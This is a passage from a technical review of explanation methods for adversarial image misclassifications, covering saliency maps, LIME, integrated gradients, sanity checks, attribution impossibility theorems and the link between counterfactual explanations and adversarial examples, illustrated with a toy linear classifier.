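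The baseline affects how much credit each input gets. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each input gets half the credit, but with (1, 0) the second input gets all of it. Both answers are right, because each explains the difference from a different starting point. The formula also implies that a pixel equal to its baseline value always scores zero, so black pixels never count when the baseline is black.

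LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no gradients at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For images, as *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of connected, similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches replaced by grey or by the patch's mean colour.
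3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches left in place, with more weight on copies close to the original.

The coefficients of the linear model are the patches' scores.

### The same methods on the toy classifier

The table shows one mid-grey pixel (brightness 0.5, weight +0.1) before and after the attack that changes every pixel by 0.01 and moves the toy classifier's logit from −5 to +5.

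| Method | Score on the clean image | Score on the adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| Integrated gradients, clean image as baseline | 0 | 0.001 |

The gradient of the logit is the list of weights, whatever the image, so the gradient map is identical before and after the attack. If the map shows absolute values, it is a uniform square, because every weight has the same size. If it keeps the signs, it is a scatter of pluses and minuses that matches the perturbation exactly, but the debugger gets the same scatter from the clean image. The gradient of the probability is also the same for both images, because the sigmoid has the same slope at 0.7% as at 99.3%. The model has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the same map as the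 gradient.

Gradient times input changes only slightly under the attack. On a colour scale from −0.1 to +0.1, a change of 0.001 is about one brightness step out of 255. The perturbation was two and a half steps, so the attack is even harder to see in the heatmap than in the picture. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers, because a linear function has the same slope all along the path.

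A debugger who has the clean image can use it as the baseline, and integrated gradients then explains exactly the shift from −5 to +5. Each pixel gets the same score, 0.001. The map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier computes, but it is uniform, so no region stands out.

LIME scores groups of pixels instead of single pixels, but this doesn't help. Suppose it divides the image into 100 squares of 10 by 10 pixels, replaces missing squares with mid-grey and fits its model to the logit. The fit is perfect because the classifier is linear, and a square's score is what its pixels add to the logit compared with grey. The attack adds 0.001 per pixel, so it raises every square's score by $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. The ranking of the squares therefore stays the same, and the square that counted most towards class B when the classifier was sure of class A still counts most towards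 B after the attack.

Unlike in the toy calculation, a real network's gradient changes a lot on the way to an adversarial image, as Sotoudeh and Thakur found, so the heatmap can change too. Real maps are also far from uniform. Simonyan and colleagues drew boxes around objects using little more than gradient maps and colour, with a network that had never seen a box in training. They got 46.4% of the images wrong in a 2013 localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner. That is poor for a dedicated system but much better than a uniform map would allow. The toy calculation therefore gives a reason for heatmaps to fail, but we need experiments to find out how often they do.

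### Clean and adversarial maps side by side

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) altered ImageNet photographs with three attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, and drew heatmaps for the label VGG16 chose for each clean and adversarial image. With every existing heatmap method they tried, the maps of the clean and adversarial images looked the same. Similarly, in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) show that the saliency map for an image of a red-winged blackbird hardly changed when an attack made the network choose another species.

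Gu and Tresp argue that a different decision should have a different explanation, so they don't count it as a strength that the map still finds the object under attack. The toy classifier suggests that their standard may be too strict. Its gradient map is identical and correct for both inputs, so two matching maps don't prove that a method is broken, but they don't help the debugger whether or not it is.

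Their own proposal starts from guided backpropagation. On photographs containing several objects, they compared the maps for different classes and found that almost the same pixels were non-zero in each. The sizes of the scores did differ, in some pairs by up to 80% on average, but the usual practice of rescaling each map before display hides this. They therefore divide each map by its own total, separately for each colour channel, and subtract one from the other:

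$$D^k = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{\sum_i s_i^k} - \frac{s^m}{\sum_i s_i^m}\right)$$

Here $s^k$ and $s^m$ are the maps for classes $k$ and $m$, and $D^k$ keeps the pixels that contribute relatively more to $k$. The reasoning is sound, because an attack succeeds by changing which logit is highest, and a map of one logit leaves out the others.

These difference maps did change under attack. For a sheepdog, the highlighted area moved from the head to the background and parts of the body. For a vulture that the network now labelled "kite", it moved from the head to the wings. When Gu and Tresp disturbed the highest-scoring pixels of adversarial images, the network recovered more accuracy if they picked the pixels using the difference maps rather than the others, until so many pixels were gone that the object was lost.

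That is some evidence that the maps find pixels that matter to the error. But vultures and kites both have wings, and the wings are in the clean photograph too, so a debugger who sees them highlighted still doesn't know what about them made the network change its answer. The subtraction also can't create a region where there is none. The toy classifier's single logit is already the difference between two classes, and its map is still uniform.

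### Attacks with a known location

Heatmaps are hard to judge by eye because nobody knows what the right map would look like. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by confining each attack to a region they had chosen. They used 112 of their own photographs, which the network could not have seen in training, and divided each into regions by colour with an algorithm. For up to ten of the largest regions in each photograph, they altered only that region until the network, Inception v3, classified the image as a wolf spider. In one picture of a flower, adding noise to a single blossom was enough. This produced 608 adversarial examples in which the location of the attack was known.

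They ran three methods on each image and measured how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the attacked region. To keep the comparison even, they gave each method as many pixels as there were in LIME's top patch, then in its top two patches, and so on up to 20. The main measure was the Jaccard index, which is the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together.

| Method | Mean rank by Jaccard index (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
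|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 |
| Gradient | 2.58 |

All three beat a random choice of pixels. They also all included pixels outside the attacked region, but Göpfert and colleagues explain that this need not be a mistake, because the network uses the whole image to choose a label. The attack only has to raise the new label's score above the others, so untouched pixels can still contribute to that score.

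The question is easier when the attack is confined to part of the image, as the toy classifier shows. If the attacker may change only ten of the 100 squares, a tenth of the pixels must produce the same shift of 10, so each must change by 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps) instead of 0.01. LIME's score for each attacked square then rises by 1, while the other scores stay the same. If pixels typically differ from mid-grey by 0.2 and the picture is unrelated to the signs of the weights, the squares' scores on the clean image vary by only about 0.2, so the attacked squares stand out clearly. In the unconfined attack, every square's score rose by 0.1 and none stood out. A good result on confined attacks therefore doesn't carry over to the panda, where the change covers the whole picture.

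In the main tests of *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) let the attack change the whole input instead of confining it to part of the input. They used an explanation method to identify the most important segments, added the perturbation to the clean input in those segments only, and checked whether the label still changed. Their label-flip rate is the share of cases in which it did.

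The first test used a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music. LIME scored rectangles of the spectrogram, the picture of a sound's frequencies over time. Its top three rectangles were enough to change "singing" to "no singing" in 32% of cases, and "no singing" to "singing" in 41%. Picking the rectangles with the largest perturbation did better for almost any number of rectangles.

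The image experiments used about 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five networks and 13 methods, nine of which were smoothed versions of the basic ones. Absolute pixel scores were averaged within each superpixel so that gradient methods could be compared with LIME on equal terms. The label-flip rates below are for the top three superpixels, out of about 11 per image.

| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
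|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 52.2% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 36.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 28.1% | 26.5% | 27.9% |

LIME again ranked first. All methods did better on AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the five networks, than on the others. Smoothing, which averages the maps of 25 noisy copies of the image, helped in some cases and hurt in others.

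Hoedt and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle to find the parts of the input that matter. The label-flip rates may not support so strong a conclusion. In the toy classifier, any three of the 11 superpixels carry about 27% of the perturbation, which moves the logit from −5 to about −2.3 and leaves the label unchanged. A low flip rate can therefore occur when the explanation is correct but the cause is spread out. Real networks flipped far more often than the toy classifier would, so their perturbations must either be more concentrated or go well past the decision boundary.

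A further test by Hoedt and colleagues avoids this problem. They kept only adversarial examples in which altering one, three or five segments was enough to change the label, so that a compact answer existed, and tested whether the methods could find those segments. With a single altered segment, LIME found the right rectangle of the spectrogram in less than half of the cases, and on Inception v3 every method missed the altered part of the image in more than half of the cases. These results conflict less with those of Göpfert and colleagues than they seem to, because Göpfert and colleagues required only more overlap than chance, while Hoedt and colleagues counted exact hits. Exact hits matter more to a human debugger who has one image and one heatmap.

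### Naming attributes of the wrong class

In any case, a location would answer only the first of the debugger's questions. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) addressed the second, which property of the input is responsible, by describing the error in words. Their data listed visible attributes for every class, such as 312 attributes for 200 species of birds. They trained a second classifier to predict these attributes from the internal features that a ResNet-152 computes from an image. This classifier then picks the class whose listed attributes are closest to the predicted ones. On clean bird photographs, it was almost as accurate as the ordinary classifier, at 76.9% against 81.0%.

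Attacking the ordinary classifier moved the predicted attributes towards the wrong class. For a painted bunting, the method gave "red belly" and "blue head", but after an attack made the classifier label the bird a herring gull, it gave "white belly" and "white head". An object detector, which the attack had not targeted, then drew a box around each attribute. On clean images the boxes were in the right places. On adversarial images the detector could locate only the attributes that both classes share, because nothing in the picture matches the others.

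A debugger can read this output, unlike most of the heatmaps here. But the image does not show a white belly. The attributes and the wrong label both come from the same disturbed features, so "white belly" mostly restates "herring gull" and doesn't explain what disturbed the features. The description may also not fit the decision it is meant to explain. With a budget of 0.01, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on birds fell from 81% to 31%, while the attribute-based classifier's fell by only about 20 points. So on roughly a quarter or more of the pictures, the attributes must have pointed to the right bird while the ordinary classifier got it wrong.

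The missing boxes are probably more useful. If the method predicts an attribute that a separate detector can't find in the picture, something is wrong with the features, and a person can confirm it at a glance.

### Letting a program read the map

Two heatmaps that look the same to a person may still differ numerically. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, used this to build a detector that needs no adversarial examples in training. They computed gradient maps for the MNIST training images and trained one small network per digit class to compress and reconstruct those maps. These networks reconstruct a map poorly when it differs from the ones they were trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is adversarial.

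With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the reconstruction error separated adversarial from clean digits with an average AUROC of 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for projected gradient descent. Ko and Lim also report that the changes in the maps were noticeable by eye, the opposite of what Gu and Tresp saw. The difference may come from the input images. Ko and Lim used a small network and handwritten digits of 784 pixels, while Gu and Tresp used a large network and photographs.

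The detector is weakest against an attacker who knows about it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that earlier work found invisible perturbations that can change a heatmap dramatically without changing the label. If attackers can change the map separately from the label, they can presumably also make it look normal. Ko and Lim did not test the detector against attackers who try to do this.

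*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) tests detection on vision transformers, which have replaced older designs in much of image recognition. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, 196 in this case, and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. Su and Luo score each patch by how much attention it receives and whether its content raises or lowers the logit of the class. Unlike most methods of this kind, theirs keeps the negative scores. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the heatmap for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the heatmap for "zebra" is the reverse.

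To detect attacks they reduce the map to one number, the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of the negative ones:

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \frac{\sum_i \max(M_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(-M_i, 0)}$$

Three attacks raised this ratio by an average of 0.46 to 0.79 on photographs with at least two kinds of object, and the rise separated adversarial from clean images with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84.

Adding up a heatmap's scores can reveal a change that no single pixel shows. Take a mid-grey image in the toy classifier, with as many positive weights as negative ones. Under gradient times input, the positive and negative scores each total 250 in magnitude before the attack, and 255 and 245 after it, so their ratio rises from 1 to 1.04. But the difference between the two totals is the logit, apart from a constant. The ratio therefore shows that the output changed, which the debugger already knew, but doesn't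 show where in the image the change was made.

Su and Luo's score is the difference between the ratio for the adversarial image and the ratio for its clean original, so computing it requires both images. Su and Luo also did not compare the score with dedicated detectors or test it against attackers who adapt to it.

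## Why a heatmap can mislead even when computed correctly

The toy classifier's heatmaps were correct but didn't help. With real networks, there is a further danger that a heatmap looks like an explanation but isn't one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

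An explanation can have either property without the other. The uniform map that integrated gradients gave for the toy classifier, with the clean image as the baseline, is faithful, but nobody would accept a plain grey square as the reason for an error. An edge detector, which draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply and involves no neural network, has the opposite problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares such drawings with a trained network's heatmaps, and some look strikingly alike. A debugger who saw the outline of a bird would probably accept it as the reason for the label "bird", although the drawing contains no information about the classifier. This failure is more dangerous, because a debugger who sees a grey square will at least look elsewhere.

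### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Adebayo and colleagues used two tests to find out which methods behave like edge detectors. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces much the same heatmap despite these changes, the heatmap can't depend on what the network learned, so it is useless for debugging.

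Both tests substantially changed the gradient maps and the maps of Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights were left. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking included the signs of the scores, its correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

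The toy classifier shows why the bird appears in the heatmap. All its weights are +0.1 or −0.1, so the absolute value of gradient times input is a tenth of each pixel's brightness. The map is therefore a dim copy of the photograph, and randomly reassigning the signs would not change it. Only the signs are specific to this classifier, and taking absolute values discards them.

The design of convolutional networks can also produce outlines in a heatmap without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a single convolutional layer followed by ReLUs, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the heatmap.

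Whether a method passes these tests depends on the images, which makes the tests less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Passing doesn't prove much either, since the toy classifier's gradient map depends entirely on its weights and still didn't help explain the attack.

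### The impossibility theorems

A debugger also wants to use a heatmap to predict how the model would respond to a different image, for instance whether darkening a highlighted patch would make the wrong label less likely. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a group of attribution methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

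The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. Let $\Phi_j$ be the score of feature $j$ (a pixel, say) for the model $f$ at the input $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of baseline inputs, which may be a single black image. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, with the baseline output now averaged over $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

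Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For these models, a linear method gives feature $j$ the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties. It adds up the model's slope along the line from the baseline to the image, and if the model is smooth enough, this total equals the difference in the model's output between the two ends. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the slope in the direction of feature $j$ comes from $f_j$ alone.

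SHAP, a widely used method from game theory, has both properties too. It starts from a baseline input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. In any order, the changes add up to the full difference in output, so the scores do too. If the model is a sum of separate functions, switching feature $j$ changes the output by the same amount in every order.

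For these sums, completeness and linearity together leave only one possible score:

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j)$$

This kind of heatmap compares the function's value at the image with its average value at the baseline. It leaves out the slope at the image, which determines how a small change to the image would affect the output.

The example below has a single pixel with brightness 0.5 and a baseline of 0. The user wants to know how the model responds to brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The model's output is linear between the points in the table.

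| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 (the image) | Output at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 1 |

Brightening the pixel raises the output of A and lowers that of B, yet both get an attribution of 0. A and C respond identically between 0.4 and 0.6, but their attributions are 0 and 1. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the image fixed and changes the slope of the line outside that range to give the attribution any chosen value.

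Now suppose a user has only the attribution and must say whether the output rises or falls. For both A and B the user sees a 0, and therefore answers "falls" with the same probability $h$. The user is right about B with probability $h$ and right about A with probability $1 - h$. These add up to 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem states this for all models with one behaviour or the other. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right about any model of the first group, and sensitivity is the lowest chance for the second:

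$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

The proof requires the class of possible models to include ones like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues call a class mildly rich if it contains models that behave in those two ways near the image and extend piecewise linearly elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition because ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function. The proof also requires the baseline to put some weight outside the range in question, as a black image usually does.

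The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved than A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it, and if the model is unusually sensitive to that feature. They determined the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, though, and a debugger is more likely to ask about a region.

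### What remains possible

The theorems don't cover the gradient because it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change is small enough. An adversarial perturbation may be too large for this result to apply, given how much the gradient changed along the way in Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests.

Knowing more about the model also helps. If it is linear, all the usual methods give the right answer. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much one has to know about models for tabular data. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. If the model can be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative, because the slope can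 change immediately away from the input. The gradient becomes informative if the function's slope and curvature have a low enough limit. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. A network with adversarial examples changes its output a great deal over a short distance, so a debugger can hardly assume a low limit on its slope.

Correlated features cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are collinear, meaning that they vary almost in step, as neighbouring pixels often do. In its experiments, SHAP's ranking of two equally important features flipped about half the time.

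The debugger can also skip the attribution and run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough random trials can determine whether a set of features matters, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 trials to detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is infeasible to search all 150,528 values of a photograph this way. Testing one specific change, such as whether blurring the sky changes the label, takes a single run.

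### Same label, different heatmap

A heatmap can also change while the label stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for small perturbations that keep the label and change the heatmap as much as possible. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference image. To compare two heatmaps, they counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels the maps shared and computed the rank correlation of all the scores.

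Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by eight brightness steps reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. (In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%.) Deliberately chosen perturbations of the same size changed the heatmaps far more, with no change of label and little change in confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt. In one photograph, which the network still labelled "trailer truck", the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. The result for random noise is arguably more worrying for a debugger, because such noise can occur without an attacker.

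Explanations that point to training examples have the same weakness. After a perturbation of eight steps to pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) found that heatmaps changed greatly while predictions stayed nearly constant, in both a vision transformer and an older convolutional network.

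The cause is geometric. A label depends on the heights of the logits at the image, while a gradient map depends on the slope there. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the slope by approximately

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope changes. For a linear model $H$ is zero, so the toy classifier's gradient map can't change at all.

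Suppose we alter the toy classifier so that it computes one weighted sum over the left half of the picture and one over the right half, and uses the larger as its logit. For a certain image the left sum is 5.0 and the right sum is 4.9. The gradient map then covers only the left half, because a tiny change on the right has no effect on the larger sum. Now someone changes each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, in the direction that raises the sum. The right sum grows by $0.001 \times 0.1 \times 5{,}000 = 0.5$ to 5.4, and the whole map moves to the right half, even though the label stays the same and the confidence rises only from 99.3% to 99.6%.

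In the original toy classifier, the attack moved the logit from −5 to +5 along a constant slope, so the label changed but the gradient map did not. In the altered version, the attack changes the slope but hardly moves the logit. Both effects come from adding up thousands of tiny changes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that in real networks, the direction that changes the heatmap fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the score fastest. A debugger therefore can't tell whether the decision has changed by checking whether the heatmap has.

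### Good test scores by another route

Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use substitute tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these tests as an open problem. Two common tests for images are insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blank picture, adds pixels in order of heatmap score and averages the label's probability along the way. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and if the heatmap is good, the probability should fall quickly.

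*Beyond Output Faithfulness* reports what happens when an algorithm optimises a heatmap directly for insertion. These are some of its results for the network VGG16 on ImageNet:

| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 |

The optimised heatmap has by far the best insertion score, but its partly filled-in pictures mostly produce the right label through features that the network did not rely on for the whole picture. For each image, the researchers identified the internal channels that supported the original prediction by switching off the most important ones until the label's probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. The optimised heatmaps kept about 80% of their score, compared with 36% to 46%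 for established methods such as Grad-CAM.

The same optimisation also made networks output a requested label for an entirely black picture in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. This suggests that the optimised pattern acts much like an adversarial perturbation, supplying evidence for the label that isn't in the photograph. The channel test is also limited because switching off channels puts a network into unnatural states. A version of the test for vision transformers did not distinguish the optimised heatmaps from those produced by two established methods.

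Of the three methods in the table, integrated gradients ranks last on insertion and first on deletion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. They trace the disagreements to choices about what an explanation is supposed to claim, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The result of a single test can also depend on its settings, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs insertion and deletion with two ways of altering the pixels.

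Many tests also record only how strongly a model responds to a change. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) gradually reveals pairs of pictures with the same object and different backgrounds, and tracks the difference in the model's output. An intermediate difference can agree with the final one, oppose it, or disappear by the end. Across 72 models, *DECAF* compares cases with responses of nearly equal size. Separating the three kinds of response gave a result that matched the model's independently measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases. Using size alone gave a match in 35.0%, about as often as guessing among three options.

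### A narrower question, stated in advance

Defenders of attribution reply that these results show people using a sound method to answer the wrong question. Ghorbani and colleagues say of their own experiments that a gradient map correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the perturbation, and that the fragility is in the network. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Shanklin and colleagues likewise want the intended use to determine the test of faithfulness.

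The reply is correct, and following it would prevent many false conclusions. But an exact answer to a narrow question can still be useless, as the toy classifier's uniform map was. A debugger may also want to know which other pictures would cause the same error. That depends on how the model responds to changed inputs, and an attribution guarantees nothing about this without further knowledge of the model.

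## Counterfactual explanations and why they produce adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its template, the model returned score $p$ because some variables had certain values, and would have returned score $p'$ if those variables had certain other values.

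One example is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. It predicted a below-average result for a student with an exam score of 30.5. The explanation was that a score of 33.0 would have raised the prediction to average. The student can understand this without knowing anything about the network's 941 weights.

### One search under two names

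Wachter and colleagues find the changed input $x'$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with its weights held fixed, $y'$ is the desired output, and $d$ measures the distance from the original input $x$. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises moving away from $x$. In practice, they solve the problem repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

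An attacker who wants a particular wrong label solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_w(x') = y'$$

Szegedy and colleagues ran this search to get photographs classified as ostriches. A large $\lambda$ enforces the same condition, so the two problems have the same solutions when they use the same distance. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

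Suppose a debugger has the toy classifier's adversarial image, with a logit of +5 for class B, and asks what would have to change for the label to be A. The nearest image labeled A, by Euclidean distance, differs in every pixel by just over 0.005, which undoes half of the attack. This counterfactual is true and minimal, but it is a list of 10,000 brightness changes too small to see. Ordinary errors have the same problem. If a network labels a winter street "shovel" because of the snow, the smallest change that removes the label is likely to be noise that leaves all the snow in place.

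### A refused loan and a mislabelled picture

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an applicant who would have got a loan if her salary had been €5,000 a year higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. She could also trick the system by claiming two more pets than she has. The table compares these two changes with the change to the toy classifier's image, assuming that each is the smallest under some distance.

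| | Higher salary, one loan fewer | Two more pets | Every pixel changed by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person can say what changed | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person can look for it in other cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is a good reason for the decision | Yes | No | No |

An explanation can be useful even when it reveals a bad reason for a decision. If a bank's engineer learns that a model would have approved a loan had the applicant owned two more pets, the engineer has found a bug and knows which variable to examine. Adversarial noise, by contrast, has no description that a person could understand and apply to other cases.

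Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the same computation produces counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and that they differ only in whether the changed features mean something to a person. An applicant understands what a salary is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone, because whatever a person would consider relevant in a picture is spread over many pixels.

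Wachter and colleagues had offered two other answers. One was that attackers use unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many variables over large changes to a few. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute changes, which tends to produce sparse answers. This does not help on the toy classifier, where lowering the logit by 5 takes a total change of 50 whether all 10,000 pixels change by 0.005 or 100 mid-grey pixels turn fully black or white. The second version is sparse and visible, but almost any 100 pixels would do, so the debugger learns nothing from which ones changed. Browne and Swift point to attacks on real networks where changing a single pixel was enough to cause an error on most images, and a person can see that pixel and still not understand the error.

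The other answer was that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that some adversarial images are still misclassified after someone prints and photographs them. Counterfactual searches on tabular data can also produce impossible worlds. In the law-school example, where race is coded as 0 or 1, the first version of the search gave one student a race of −0.65 and another 2.02. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by allowing only 0 and 1 and by rescaling the variables, which they could do because they knew what each variable meant. Nobody has a comparable rule for pixels.

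Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network instead. A counterfactual might then be that the label would have been "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that the example is contrived, because many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Adversarial images can also activate neurons for things that aren't in the picture, as in the panda case from the first section, where neurons for a guenon's face were active. A person could understand a counterfactual about those neurons, but it would not identify what in the image had activated them.

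### Misclassification as the dividing line

Freiesleben objects that meaning cannot define the difference, since people also attack models whose inputs are meaningful, as the pets example shows. The proposed definitions differ in two other ways. A counterfactual is the closest input with a different label:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

An adversarial input $a$ only has to be close enough, but its label must be wrong:

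$$d(x, a) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(x), \qquad f(a) \neq y_{\text{true}}(a)$$

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is never wrong. It still has counterfactuals, such as the 9 that looks most like a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples.

This is convincing as a definition, but it doesn't separate changes that explain a decision from changes that don't. The pets claim leads to a wrong decision but is still informative. Conversely, if a debugger starts from the panda that GoogLeNet labels "gibbon" and asks for the smallest change that restores "panda", the resulting picture has the correct label. By these definitions it is a counterfactual and not an adversarial example, even though the change is still noise.

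Freiesleben's account of why the search so often ends in an error on images is more useful to a debugger. Training images fill a tiny part of the input space, and those of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to lie where there was no training data and the network's outputs are unreliable. This fits the finding that class regions extend through almost all the input space.

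Requiring the counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input also removes changes that had no effect on the decision. If an applicant receives one that is merely close, it may include an irrelevant change of gender, and she would wrongly conclude that gender was a cause. For images, however, the smallest change that alters the classification usually looks like noise, so a readable explanation requires giving up some closeness.

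### Penalising changes inside the network

Russell later returned to the problem with two colleagues. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, start from the observation that a small change to the input can grow from layer to layer until it is large enough to change the label. They therefore look for a perturbation that changes the label while changing the intermediate layers as little as possible. They minimise

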